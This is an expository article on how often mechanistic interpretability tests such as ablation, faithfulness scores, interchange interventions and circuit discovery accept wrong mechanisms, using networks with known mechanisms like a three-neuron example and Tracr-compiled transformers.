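# How often interpretability methods confirm wrong mechanisms in models whose mechanism is known

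## What a false confirmation is and how a known mechanism exposes it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers propose that certain parts of a trained network carry out a certain computation, then test the proposal, usually by overwriting some of the network's internal values and watching the output. A false confirmation occurs when a false proposal passes such a test. Nobody can say how often this happens in an ordinary network, because nobody knows its true mechanism. To count false confirmations, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know, and they have built several kinds over the past few years.

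### Transformers and circuits

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to each vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

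$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The running total $h$ is the residual stream. $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes weights over the available tokens and adds a weighted mix of vectors derived from them to the stream. $\mathrm{MLP}$ is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

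Each component only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the original embedding plus one contribution per component. A researcher can therefore replace one contribution and let the rest of the network run, which the tests in this literature depend on.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them. A circuit hypothesis is the claim that a given circuit produces a particular behaviour and, implicitly, that the rest of the network doesn't matter for that behaviour. The best-known example concerns indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified IOI circuit in which one head detects the name that occurs twice, a second passes that name along as one to suppress, and a third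 raises the score of every other name. A hypothesis like this can be wrong about which heads take part, or only about what they compute.

### Ablation and faithfulness

The simplest test is ablation, which replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with something that carries no information about that input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs, and resampling uses its value on some other input. The choice affects the result. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for resampling, which is that it uses only values the component takes on some input, whereas the rest of the network may never otherwise receive a row of zeros. Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to contain a known circuit and found that mean-ablating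 components outside the circuit had no effect on the output, but zero-ablating them did. They leave open whether the circuits differ slightly from what the training was meant to produce, or zero ablation is misleading.

One can ablate the proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour collapses, which tests whether the circuit is necessary. Or one can ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour survives, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Faithfulness is a measure of the sufficiency kind. Mueller and colleagues define it as

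$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(N)$ is the full network's score on the task, $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. The score is typically a logit difference, meaning how strongly the model prefers the correct answer over a chosen wrong one. If the full network scores 4.0, the fully ablated one 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is 2.8 divided by 3.5, or 0.8.

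A faithfulness value above 1 is possible because a circuit may leave out components that were hurting performance. Mueller and colleagues note that the literature has used "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding every part that affects it, and they propose a separate measure for each. Neither measure shows what the components inside the circuit compute, and any other subset of components that reproduces the output will score just as well.

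### Interchange interventions

Researchers use interchange interventions to test a claim about what a component computes. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace chosen internal values with the values from a run on another input, the source. They then make the matching swap in the proposed algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one and stores the carry in two particular features of the residual stream. The base input is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the source input is 30 + 47, where it is 0. Setting the carry to 0 in the algorithm changes its answer for the base input from 42 to 32. If the hypothesis is right, overwriting those two features with their values from 30 + 47 should make the network answer 32 as well.

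Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which algorithm and network agree. In the form that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give it,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big\{\mathrm{IntInv}(A, b, s, V) = \mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $A$ is the algorithm, $N$ is the network, $V$ is a variable in the algorithm, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network that supposedly holds $V$. $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of model $M$ on base input $b$ when $V$ is set to the value it has on source input $s$. With large models, researchers sample pairs $(b, s)$ instead of trying them all.

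Their smallest example is a network with two hidden units that computes logical AND on inputs of 0 or 1. The first unit's value is $0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$, the second's is $0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the network outputs "true" when they add up to more than 1. It is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that each unit represents the corresponding input. When the base is (false, true) and the first unit's value is swapped in from the source (true, false), the hypothesized algorithm combines two "true" values and returns "true". The network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network and the algorithm agree on 26 of the 32 possible swaps (16 pairs of inputs for each unit), an IIA of 81.25%.

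That score is less impressive than it looks, because a unit with no influence on the output would already reach 75%, since the algorithm predicts no change on 24 of the 32 swaps. On the eight swaps where the algorithm predicts a change, the network agrees on four. Mueller and colleagues warn that a naive choice of input pairs can undersample these crucial cases. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that in the extreme case, where base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

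### The rate and the numbers that resemble it

Faithfulness and IIA are scores. They become a test once somebody fixes a rule for acceptance, say a faithfulness above 0.9. The false confirmation rate of that test is then

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{hypothesis false})$$

the share of false hypotheses put to the test that it accepts. Statisticians would recognise it as a Type I error rate, with "the proposed mechanism is absent" as the null hypothesis. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper about false positives in AI-assisted science generally, argue that nearly everything hangs on this quantity. A pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by $P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true})$ divided by $P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false})$. For a reasonably powerful test the top of that fraction is close to 1, so the strength of the evidence depends on the bottom.

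It is easy to confuse this rate with the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. An illustration with invented numbers shows how far apart they can be. A test accepts 90% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, and one hypothesis in ten is true. Out of 100 hypotheses:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| False | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

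The false confirmation rate is 20%, yet only 9 of the 27 accepted hypotheses, a third, are true. The general formula comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. With $R$ for the ratio of true to false hypotheses, $1-\beta$ for the share of true ones accepted and $\alpha$ for the share of false ones accepted, the share of accepted hypotheses that are true is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha}$$

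Here $R$ is 1/9, which again gives one third. The same test would have given 82% if half of the hypotheses had been true, and about 4% if one in a hundred had been. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, replied that Ioannidis's argument that most published findings are false was partly circular. They agreed, though, that the probability of a hypothesis depends on much more than the result of the test.

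Nobody knows $R$ in interpretability. It may be fairly high for circuits that people propose after months of manual work. It is presumably tiny for an automated search through the subgraphs of a network with thousands of connections, and in that case most accepted circuits would be false even if the false confirmation rate were low.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted claims that are false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured rates between about 0.4 and 0.95 for language-model pipelines that search for patterns in another model's behaviour. The claims were about behaviour rather than mechanism. Calculating a false confirmation rate from these values would also require knowing how many false claims the pipelines considered and dropped.

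Many benchmark results instead count errors in the parts of a circuit. Circuit discovery is the automated search for the circuit behind a behaviour, and where the true circuit is known, the connections (edges) that a method returns can be checked against the real ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this on 16 small transformers with known circuits. A popular method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, returned on average 0.54 spurious edges per case and missed 1.65. Its precision (the share of returned edges that are real) was 0.85, and its recall (the share of real edges that it returned) was 0.49. The paper calls the 0.54 a "false-positive rate", but it is a count of edges per case, and the comparison doesn't involve accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The method added no spurious edges in 12 of the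 16 cases, but it never returned exactly the right circuit, mostly because it missed edges. A circuit with no spurious edges and half of its real edges missing is a false hypothesis if the claim was that these edges are the mechanism, but not if the claim was only that they take part in it.

Benchmarks often summarise a discovery method by the area under its ROC curve (AUROC). Most such methods give every edge a score and keep those above a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept at each possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn true edge scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mueller and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.81, against 0.44 for random scores, on a transformer they trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

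A researcher using a discovery method, however, picks one threshold and looks at the resulting circuit. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Two methods could both have an AUROC of 0.85, for example. The first keeps 70% of the true edges before it includes any false ones, and ranks the remaining edges at random. The second has an ROC curve that rises in a straight line to the point where it has kept 90% of the true edges and 20% of the false ones, then continues in another straight line to the top-right corner. To keep 70% of the true edges, the second method has to include almost 16% of the false ones. With a thousand edges outside the circuit, that is more than 150 false edges, while the first method would include none.

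### Which false hypotheses

$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false})$ is an average over false hypotheses. Any real network has far too many possible false hypotheses to test, so researchers have to choose some, and the rate they report is meaningless unless they say how they chose.

The easiest wrong mechanism to test against is a random circuit. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any circuit with random sets of components of the same size. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, includes such a check and reports that a random subgraph with as many edges as the discovered circuit is unfaithful. The check is worth running because it rules out the possibility that any circuit of that size would pass. But random edges will often fail even to connect the input to the output, so a test can reject thousands of random circuits and still be unable to catch a plausible mistake.

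Plausible mistakes are near misses, such as the right circuit with one head swapped for its neighbour, or the right heads with the wrong variable assigned to them. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe the same problem in research that reconstructs what a person saw from their brain activity. A common check is whether a reconstruction matches the true image better than it matches a decoy. If the decoy comes from a different category, a reconstruction that captures only the category can still pass, so the pass rate for bad reconstructions depends on the decoys.

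The most demanding test uses false hypotheses that someone has optimised to pass, and it is probably also the closest to practice. Some discovery methods train a mask over the network's edges so that the surviving circuit preserves the model's behaviour. Distributed alignment search, a method for locating variables, adjusts directions inside the network until interchange interventions agree with the algorithm as often as possible. The hypotheses these methods return have already done well on the score researchers would use to test them, at least on the training inputs. Milder selection has a similar effect. If a test accepts 20% of false hypotheses and a researcher tries five independent false ones and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the related point that a score from one fixed sample is least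 trustworthy in circuit searches, because they scan many candidates and refine them along the way.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows how much the choice of rival circuits matters when faithfulness is used to rank circuits of equal size. On one transformer with a known circuit, faithfulness never ranked a wrong candidate above the true circuit. When neither candidate was the true circuit, it ranked the worse one higher in 4.5% of pairs under resampling, 9.9% under mean ablation and 18.2% under zero ablation. Comparing candidates only with the true circuit would have given an error rate of zero. That comparison isn't possible in an ordinary model, where the true circuit is unknown and researchers have only candidates to compare.

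### Why an ordinary model cannot supply the count

Computing a false confirmation rate requires hypotheses known to be false, and computing it for near misses also requires knowing the correct mechanism. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether a procedure for checking circuits separates true circuits from false ones before trusting it, but that nobody has the true circuits for the models people care about.

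The usual substitute for a known mechanism is a published circuit that people found by hand, most often the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. *MechRL*, for instance, measures "ground-truth recovery", which is how many components of the published circuit a new one contains. But the published circuit is itself a hypothesis, which its discoverers accepted because of ablations and similar interventions. Gupta and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for such circuits, and that they are not completely faithful to the model. If a new method disagrees with the published circuit, either could be wrong, and even if they agree, both may have made the same mistake because they relied on the same kind of test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this, as it reports that circuit-level evidence does not hold up when one defensible analysis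 is replaced with another. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues report AUROC only for the model they had trained to contain a known circuit, and use measures based on faithfulness for the ordinary language models.

The mechanism therefore has to be known before the test is run. Researchers have set the weights of small networks by hand, compiled programs into transformers, trained transformers to implement a chosen circuit, and fine-tuned language models to carry a hidden rule or behaviour. They can then write a hypothesis about such a model that is known to be false and check whether it passes the test. The smallest of these networks have so few parts that a reader can check every step by hand.

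## A three-neuron network in which patching confirms the wrong variable

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. An input $x$ produces the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the network copies its input through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds $x$, but its outgoing weight is zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call $h_2$ dormant because it is 0 on every input, although changing it would change the output.

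Suppose a researcher uses interchange interventions, also known as patching, to find where this network stores $x$. The base input is 1 and the source input is 3. Patching $h_3$ gives the hidden state $(1, 0, 3)$ and the expected output, 3. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$, separately or together, leaves the output at 1. So far, the test correctly identifies $h_3$.

Researchers often patch directions instead of whole units, because networks seem to spread many variables over several units. A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1, and patching along it replaces only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

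$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ involves only $h_1$ and $h_2$. The base state has the value $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ and the source state has $3/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$. The hidden state becomes $(2, 1, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as when $h_3$ is patched.

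For every base $x$ and source $x'$, the patched state is $\left(\frac{x+x'}{2}, \frac{x'-x}{2}, x\right)$ and the output is $x'$. The hypothesis that this direction carries $x$ to the output therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and testing more inputs would not show that it is wrong.

### What makes the patch succeed

Because $h_1$ differs between the two inputs, the state's value along $v$ differs too. The patch removes this difference by moving the state along $v$, which changes both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output depends on $h_2$, which now has a value it never takes when the network runs normally.

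The general recipe combines a disconnected direction that varies with the input and a dormant direction that can change the output. Patching along either one alone does nothing. In a transformer's MLP layer, the disconnected directions are those that the layer's output matrix $W$ maps to zero, known as its null space. If the two directions are perpendicular and mixed equally, the patch changes the layer's output by

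$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_{\text{disc}} \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v_{\text{disc}} \cdot h_{\text{base}})\; W v_{\text{dorm}}$$

In the example, the bracketed term is 2 and $W v_{\text{dorm}}$ is 2, so the output rises by 2. The match with $h_3$ is exact only because the weight on $h_2$ cancels the factor of one half. With a weight of 1, the output would be 2 instead of 3.

Patching along a direction at angle $\alpha$ from $h_1$ towards $h_2$ produces a fraction $\sin 2\alpha$ of the full change, so the effect is strongest at 45°, where the direction weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally.

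Based on this account, Makelov and colleagues propose a diagnostic that removes the disconnected part of a direction and patches along what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch depended on a part of the activation that doesn't affect the output. Removing $h_1$ from $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves $h_2$, which is 0 for both inputs, so the new patch has no effect.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

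They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. In the published circuit, four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to attend to the other name. The layer-8 MLP sits between the two groups, and the original circuit analysis found that it contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction in this MLP's 3,072 hidden activations. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected from it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A drop of 100% means the preference is gone on average, and a larger drop means the model now prefers the wrong name. The test sentences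 used a template, names and objects that did not occur in training.

| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Similarly, in the small network, patching the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ has the full effect, although patching both neurons together has none. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect under the diagnostic. That comparison is a little loose, because every residual-stream direction is connected to something downstream, and Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it had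 no direct effect on three of the later heads.

Their most persuasive check used an MLP with random weights. They trained a direction in its activations and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. The preference fell by even more than 46.7%. Random weights cannot contain a learned mechanism for this task, so the effect probably depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything it has learned.

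They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could change which city the model named for a landmark, but the effect vanished without the disconnected part of that direction. This may explain why researchers had been able to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how the network represents information, and think a good method should find them.

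Wu and colleagues argue that the diagnostic would also reject $h_3$. The null space of the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$ is a plane that contains both $h_1$ and the vector $(0, -1, 2)$, so $h_3$ has a disconnected part too. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch with this vector from a source of 5 into a base of 1, they get 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change.

The calculation is flawed because the patching formula applies only to vectors of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along that vector gives 5, the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make $h_3$ look even more illusory, but it does the opposite.

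The rescaled diagnostic has a different problem, because $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves exactly the same remainder and also passes. With a single output, removing the whole null space leaves only one direction, so the diagnostic can't tell any two candidates apart. It can separate them only if we remove $h_1$ alone, which assumes that the individual neurons are the right parts to consider. In GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain, the diagnostic can at least give different results for different directions.

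Wu and colleagues' better argument is that the network has two correct descriptions. The network computes $x - x + x$ when described in terms of $h_3$ and the diagonal directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Changing either the first or the last $x$ to $x'$ gives $x'$. Ablation doesn't show which description is right either. Removing only the part of the state along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, which gives an output of 0, so that direction looks necessary too.

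Patching correctly shows that one can control the output through this direction. But if the neurons are the network's parts, it would be wrong to conclude that $x$ normally reaches the output through $h_1$ and $h_2$, because setting both to zero never changes the output. However, the network is linear, so nothing in its computation makes the neurons a
better choice of parts than other directions. Makelov and colleagues concede this and show that, after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, the diagonal direction plays the role of $h_3$. In those coordinates, $h_3$ is itself a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. They respond that in a transformer the equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, which have recognisably different functions.

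In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example that is harder to dismiss by rotating the coordinates. The individual units matter in their network because it applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each of three hidden units. It assigns an input to class A if the units sum to more than zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to the network's internal state makes it classify both of its class-B examples as class A. For one of them, the entire effect comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues. Grant, Han and colleagues argue that such departures from natural activity can be harmless or harmful, depending on what the researcher wants to claim.

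The GPT-2 result also depends on what counts as passing. The trained MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that the model's preference can shrink by half without any answer changing. Makelov and colleagues respond that several heads share the signal, so one component should rarely flip an answer alone. A researcher would have wrongly confirmed this direction only by accepting a 46.7% drop in the preference as sufficient, without requiring high interchange intervention accuracy. Even then, the evidence that this is a mistake comes from earlier experiments on an ordinary model whose true mechanism nobody knows.

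### Learned directions that outdo the whole state

Makelov and colleagues advise patching in the residual stream, where no connection can bypass the patch, and looking for evidence beyond the change in output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches in the residual stream and also avoids choosing directions for their patching effect. The second precaution may matter more, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found had a larger effect (140.7%) than the entire state containing it (123.6%).

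*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures how common this is. It compares each trained direction with whole-state patching, which copies the full activation at the same place and involves no training. If the network responds roughly linearly to the patch, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole state. In the three-unit network the sum is exact. With base 1 and source 3, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ adds 2 to the output, patching along $(-1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ subtracts 2, and patching $h_3$ adds 2, for a total of 2.

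Patching one direction can therefore change the output more than patching the whole hidden state, if the other directions change the output the opposite way. Training that rewards a larger effect will tend to find such a direction. In the small network, the strongest direction lies halfway between $(1, 0, 1)$, along which the hidden state varies, and the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. It produces 2.08 times the correct change, so patching from 3 into 1 gives an output of about 5.2 instead of 3.

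Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first tested the model's final internal state, where copying the whole state from the source run has the same effect as switching the input. Directions trained by DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically 1.6 to 3 times as large. When they changed only the loss, so that it penalised any deviation from the effect of switching the input, the directions' effects differed from it by a median of 3%. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective.

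They also tested 18,221 locations in six smaller models, where each location was one part of the sentence at one layer of the residual stream. DAS scored significantly higher than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, about 90%. At those locations, median interchange intervention accuracy was also higher, at 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for whole-state patching.

At 4,630 locations, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even with the best choice of one other part of the sentence to patch alongside. DAS found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of these, or 93%. This figure overstates the false confirmation rate for the claim that the network uses the location, because most of the effects were tiny. Their median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, so a reasonable threshold would reject most of them. Some of the locations may also matter, since Tanyel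 and Ayvaz note that their reference would miss a mechanism that works only through three or more parts of the sentence together.

Comparison with patching the full hidden layer doesn't catch every wrong direction either. In the three-unit network, patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has exactly the same effect as patching the full layer, so the comparison shows no excess.

### From a counterexample to a rate

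The three-unit network proves that a wrong account of how a variable reaches the output can pass every possible interchange intervention, provided one accepts the network's neurons as its parts. This example doesn't establish how often the error happens, even in this network, because the rate depends on how the tested directions are chosen. Every direction in the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is wrong. If a test accepts a direction when patching along it produces at least 90% of the correct change, it will accept directions between about 32° and 58° from $h_1$, or 14% of those drawn at random from the plane. A search for the strongest direction in that plane would settle at 45° and pass every time.

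In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) expect suitable pairs of disconnected and dormant directions to occur in ordinary networks wherever an unused MLP layer lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They call their argument informal and say they have not proved it. Atticus Geiger is an author of both this version and the reply.

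## Tracr: transformers compiled from programs

The three-unit network is small enough to check by hand, but it has no attention heads and only copies its input. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler, also called Tracr, that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out, so a researcher knows what every component does before running any test.

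### RASP

The programs are written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each token of the input. Two variables come built in: `tokens` holds the tokens themselves and `indices` holds their positions, counting from 0. Programs make new variables with three operations:

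- An elementwise operation changes each value separately, roughly as an MLP does. For example, `tokens == "x"` gives 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere.
- `select` compares every position with every other position and returns a grid of ones and zeros. The grid plays the role of an attention pattern, since each row marks the positions that one token looks at.
- `aggregate` takes such a grid and a sequence, and gives each token the average of the values at the positions it looks at. A `select` followed by an `aggregate` does the job of one attention head.

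Because the operations match parts of a transformer, one can work out the minimum number of layers and maximum number of heads a program needs. When Weiss and her co-authors trained transformers on the same tasks, these numbers helped predict what size of model could solve them.

Lindner and colleagues' main example is `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
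prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The second line makes each token look at itself and everything before it. On the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

| Position | Token | `is_x` | Positions averaged | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0–1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0–2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0–3 | 1/2 |

### From program to weights

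Tracr first turns the program into a graph of which variables depend on which. It then lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. Next it translates each operation separately, turning elementwise operations into MLPs and each `select` and `aggregate` pair into an attention head. It places these blocks in layers so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on. Finally, it gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices.

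The MLP for `is_x` is a lookup table. The attention head is harder to build because it computes its weights with a softmax, which can't produce exact zeros. Tracr multiplies the head's scores by 100, so the selected positions share nearly all the weight equally. At the last token of "x a c x", each of the four positions gets a weight of 1/4, and the head writes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2 into the residual stream. Tracr also puts a special token at the start of every input, so that a head can attend to it when the program selects no positions.

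The compiled model has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The model has two attention layers and two MLPs, because the architecture alternates between them and starts with attention, but the first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. The true circuit therefore runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the head in the second attention layer, then to the output. The head also needs the positions, which it gets directly from the input. Whether this connection belongs in the circuit depends on how one tests it.

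### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used two compiled models to test ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that searches for circuits by deleting edges. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time, replacing what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted input. It deletes the edge for good if

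$$D(G, H_{\text{new}}) - D(G, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of it so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the edge, and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. For language models, $D$ is usually the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The compiled models don't output probabilities, so Conmy and colleagues used the distance between the output vectors.

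One model computed the fraction of "x" tokens, as above, and the other reversed a list. The reference circuits had 10 and 15 edges, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they had adapted to find circuits: subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over components, and HISP, which ranks components using gradients. These were the AUROC scores for finding the right edges:

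| Ablation | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Fraction of "x" | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Resampling | Reverse | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Zero | Fraction of "x" | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Zero | Reverse | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

These curves fill the gaps between measured points in the most pessimistic way, so a method that could return only the empty graph and the full graph would score 0. A score of 0.2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method is worse than guessing.

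With zero ablation, ACDC found both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain why it did so badly with resampling. In the "x" model, the direct edge from the input to the head supplies only the positions, which are the same in every input. Removing the edge therefore changes nothing under resampling, but breaks the model under zero ablation. The reference circuit included every edge that matters under zero ablation, so a method that used resampling scored worse for leaving out edges that have no effect under resampling. Conmy and colleagues had noticed part of the problem, and describe randomising the positions in corrupted inputs because ACDC otherwise missed components that depend only on position.

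Miller and colleagues changed the two older methods to work on edges instead of whole components, and scored all three methods against the edges that matter under resampling. All three recovered both circuits perfectly. So the low scores in the table aren't evidence that ACDC confirms wrong mechanisms. They show that even someone who knows every weight of a model has to decide whether supplying the positions is part of the task before they can say which circuit is the true one.

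Later methods have done just as well on compiled models. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) recovered the same two circuits perfectly by training a mask over edges, using zero ablation. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports that another pruning method found every neuron of the circuits in four compiled string-editing programs. Because so many methods score perfectly, compiled models are useful for detecting broken methods but hardly for ranking good ones. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a perfectly faithful circuit can still misrepresent what the full model computes.

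Conmy and colleagues give an example of this in a tiny transformer they built by hand. Two heads feed an MLP that computes logical OR, as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, and both heads output 1 on the only test input. Removing one head's edge leaves the output at 1, so ACDC deletes that edge. Removing the other edge as well would change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit matches the model exactly on this input, so a faithfulness test would accept it, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. Subnetwork probing also found only one of the two heads, and HISP found neither.

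Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on a network that shouldn't contain the mechanism. They took a small language model that can continue repeated text, shuffled its weights within each layer, and searched the shuffled network for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's behaviour. All the methods did worse than on the trained network. But with zero ablation, subnetwork probing and HISP still brought the shuffled network's outputs closer to the original's. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. They set no threshold for accepting a circuit, so the test compares the methods but doesn't give a false confirmation rate.

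### Hypothesis tests for circuits

ACDC proposes circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead developed statistical tests for circuits that somebody has already proposed. Three of these tests are strict:

- Equivalence tests whether the circuit preserves the model's performance. On a random input, the circuit should be as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it. The test allows the circuit's share of wins to be anywhere between 40% and 60%.
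- Independence tests whether the mechanism is located in the circuit. With the circuit knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality tests whether the circuit has unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record how much the score changes. Repeating this shows how much a presumably useless edge matters, and every edge in the circuit should matter more than most of these.

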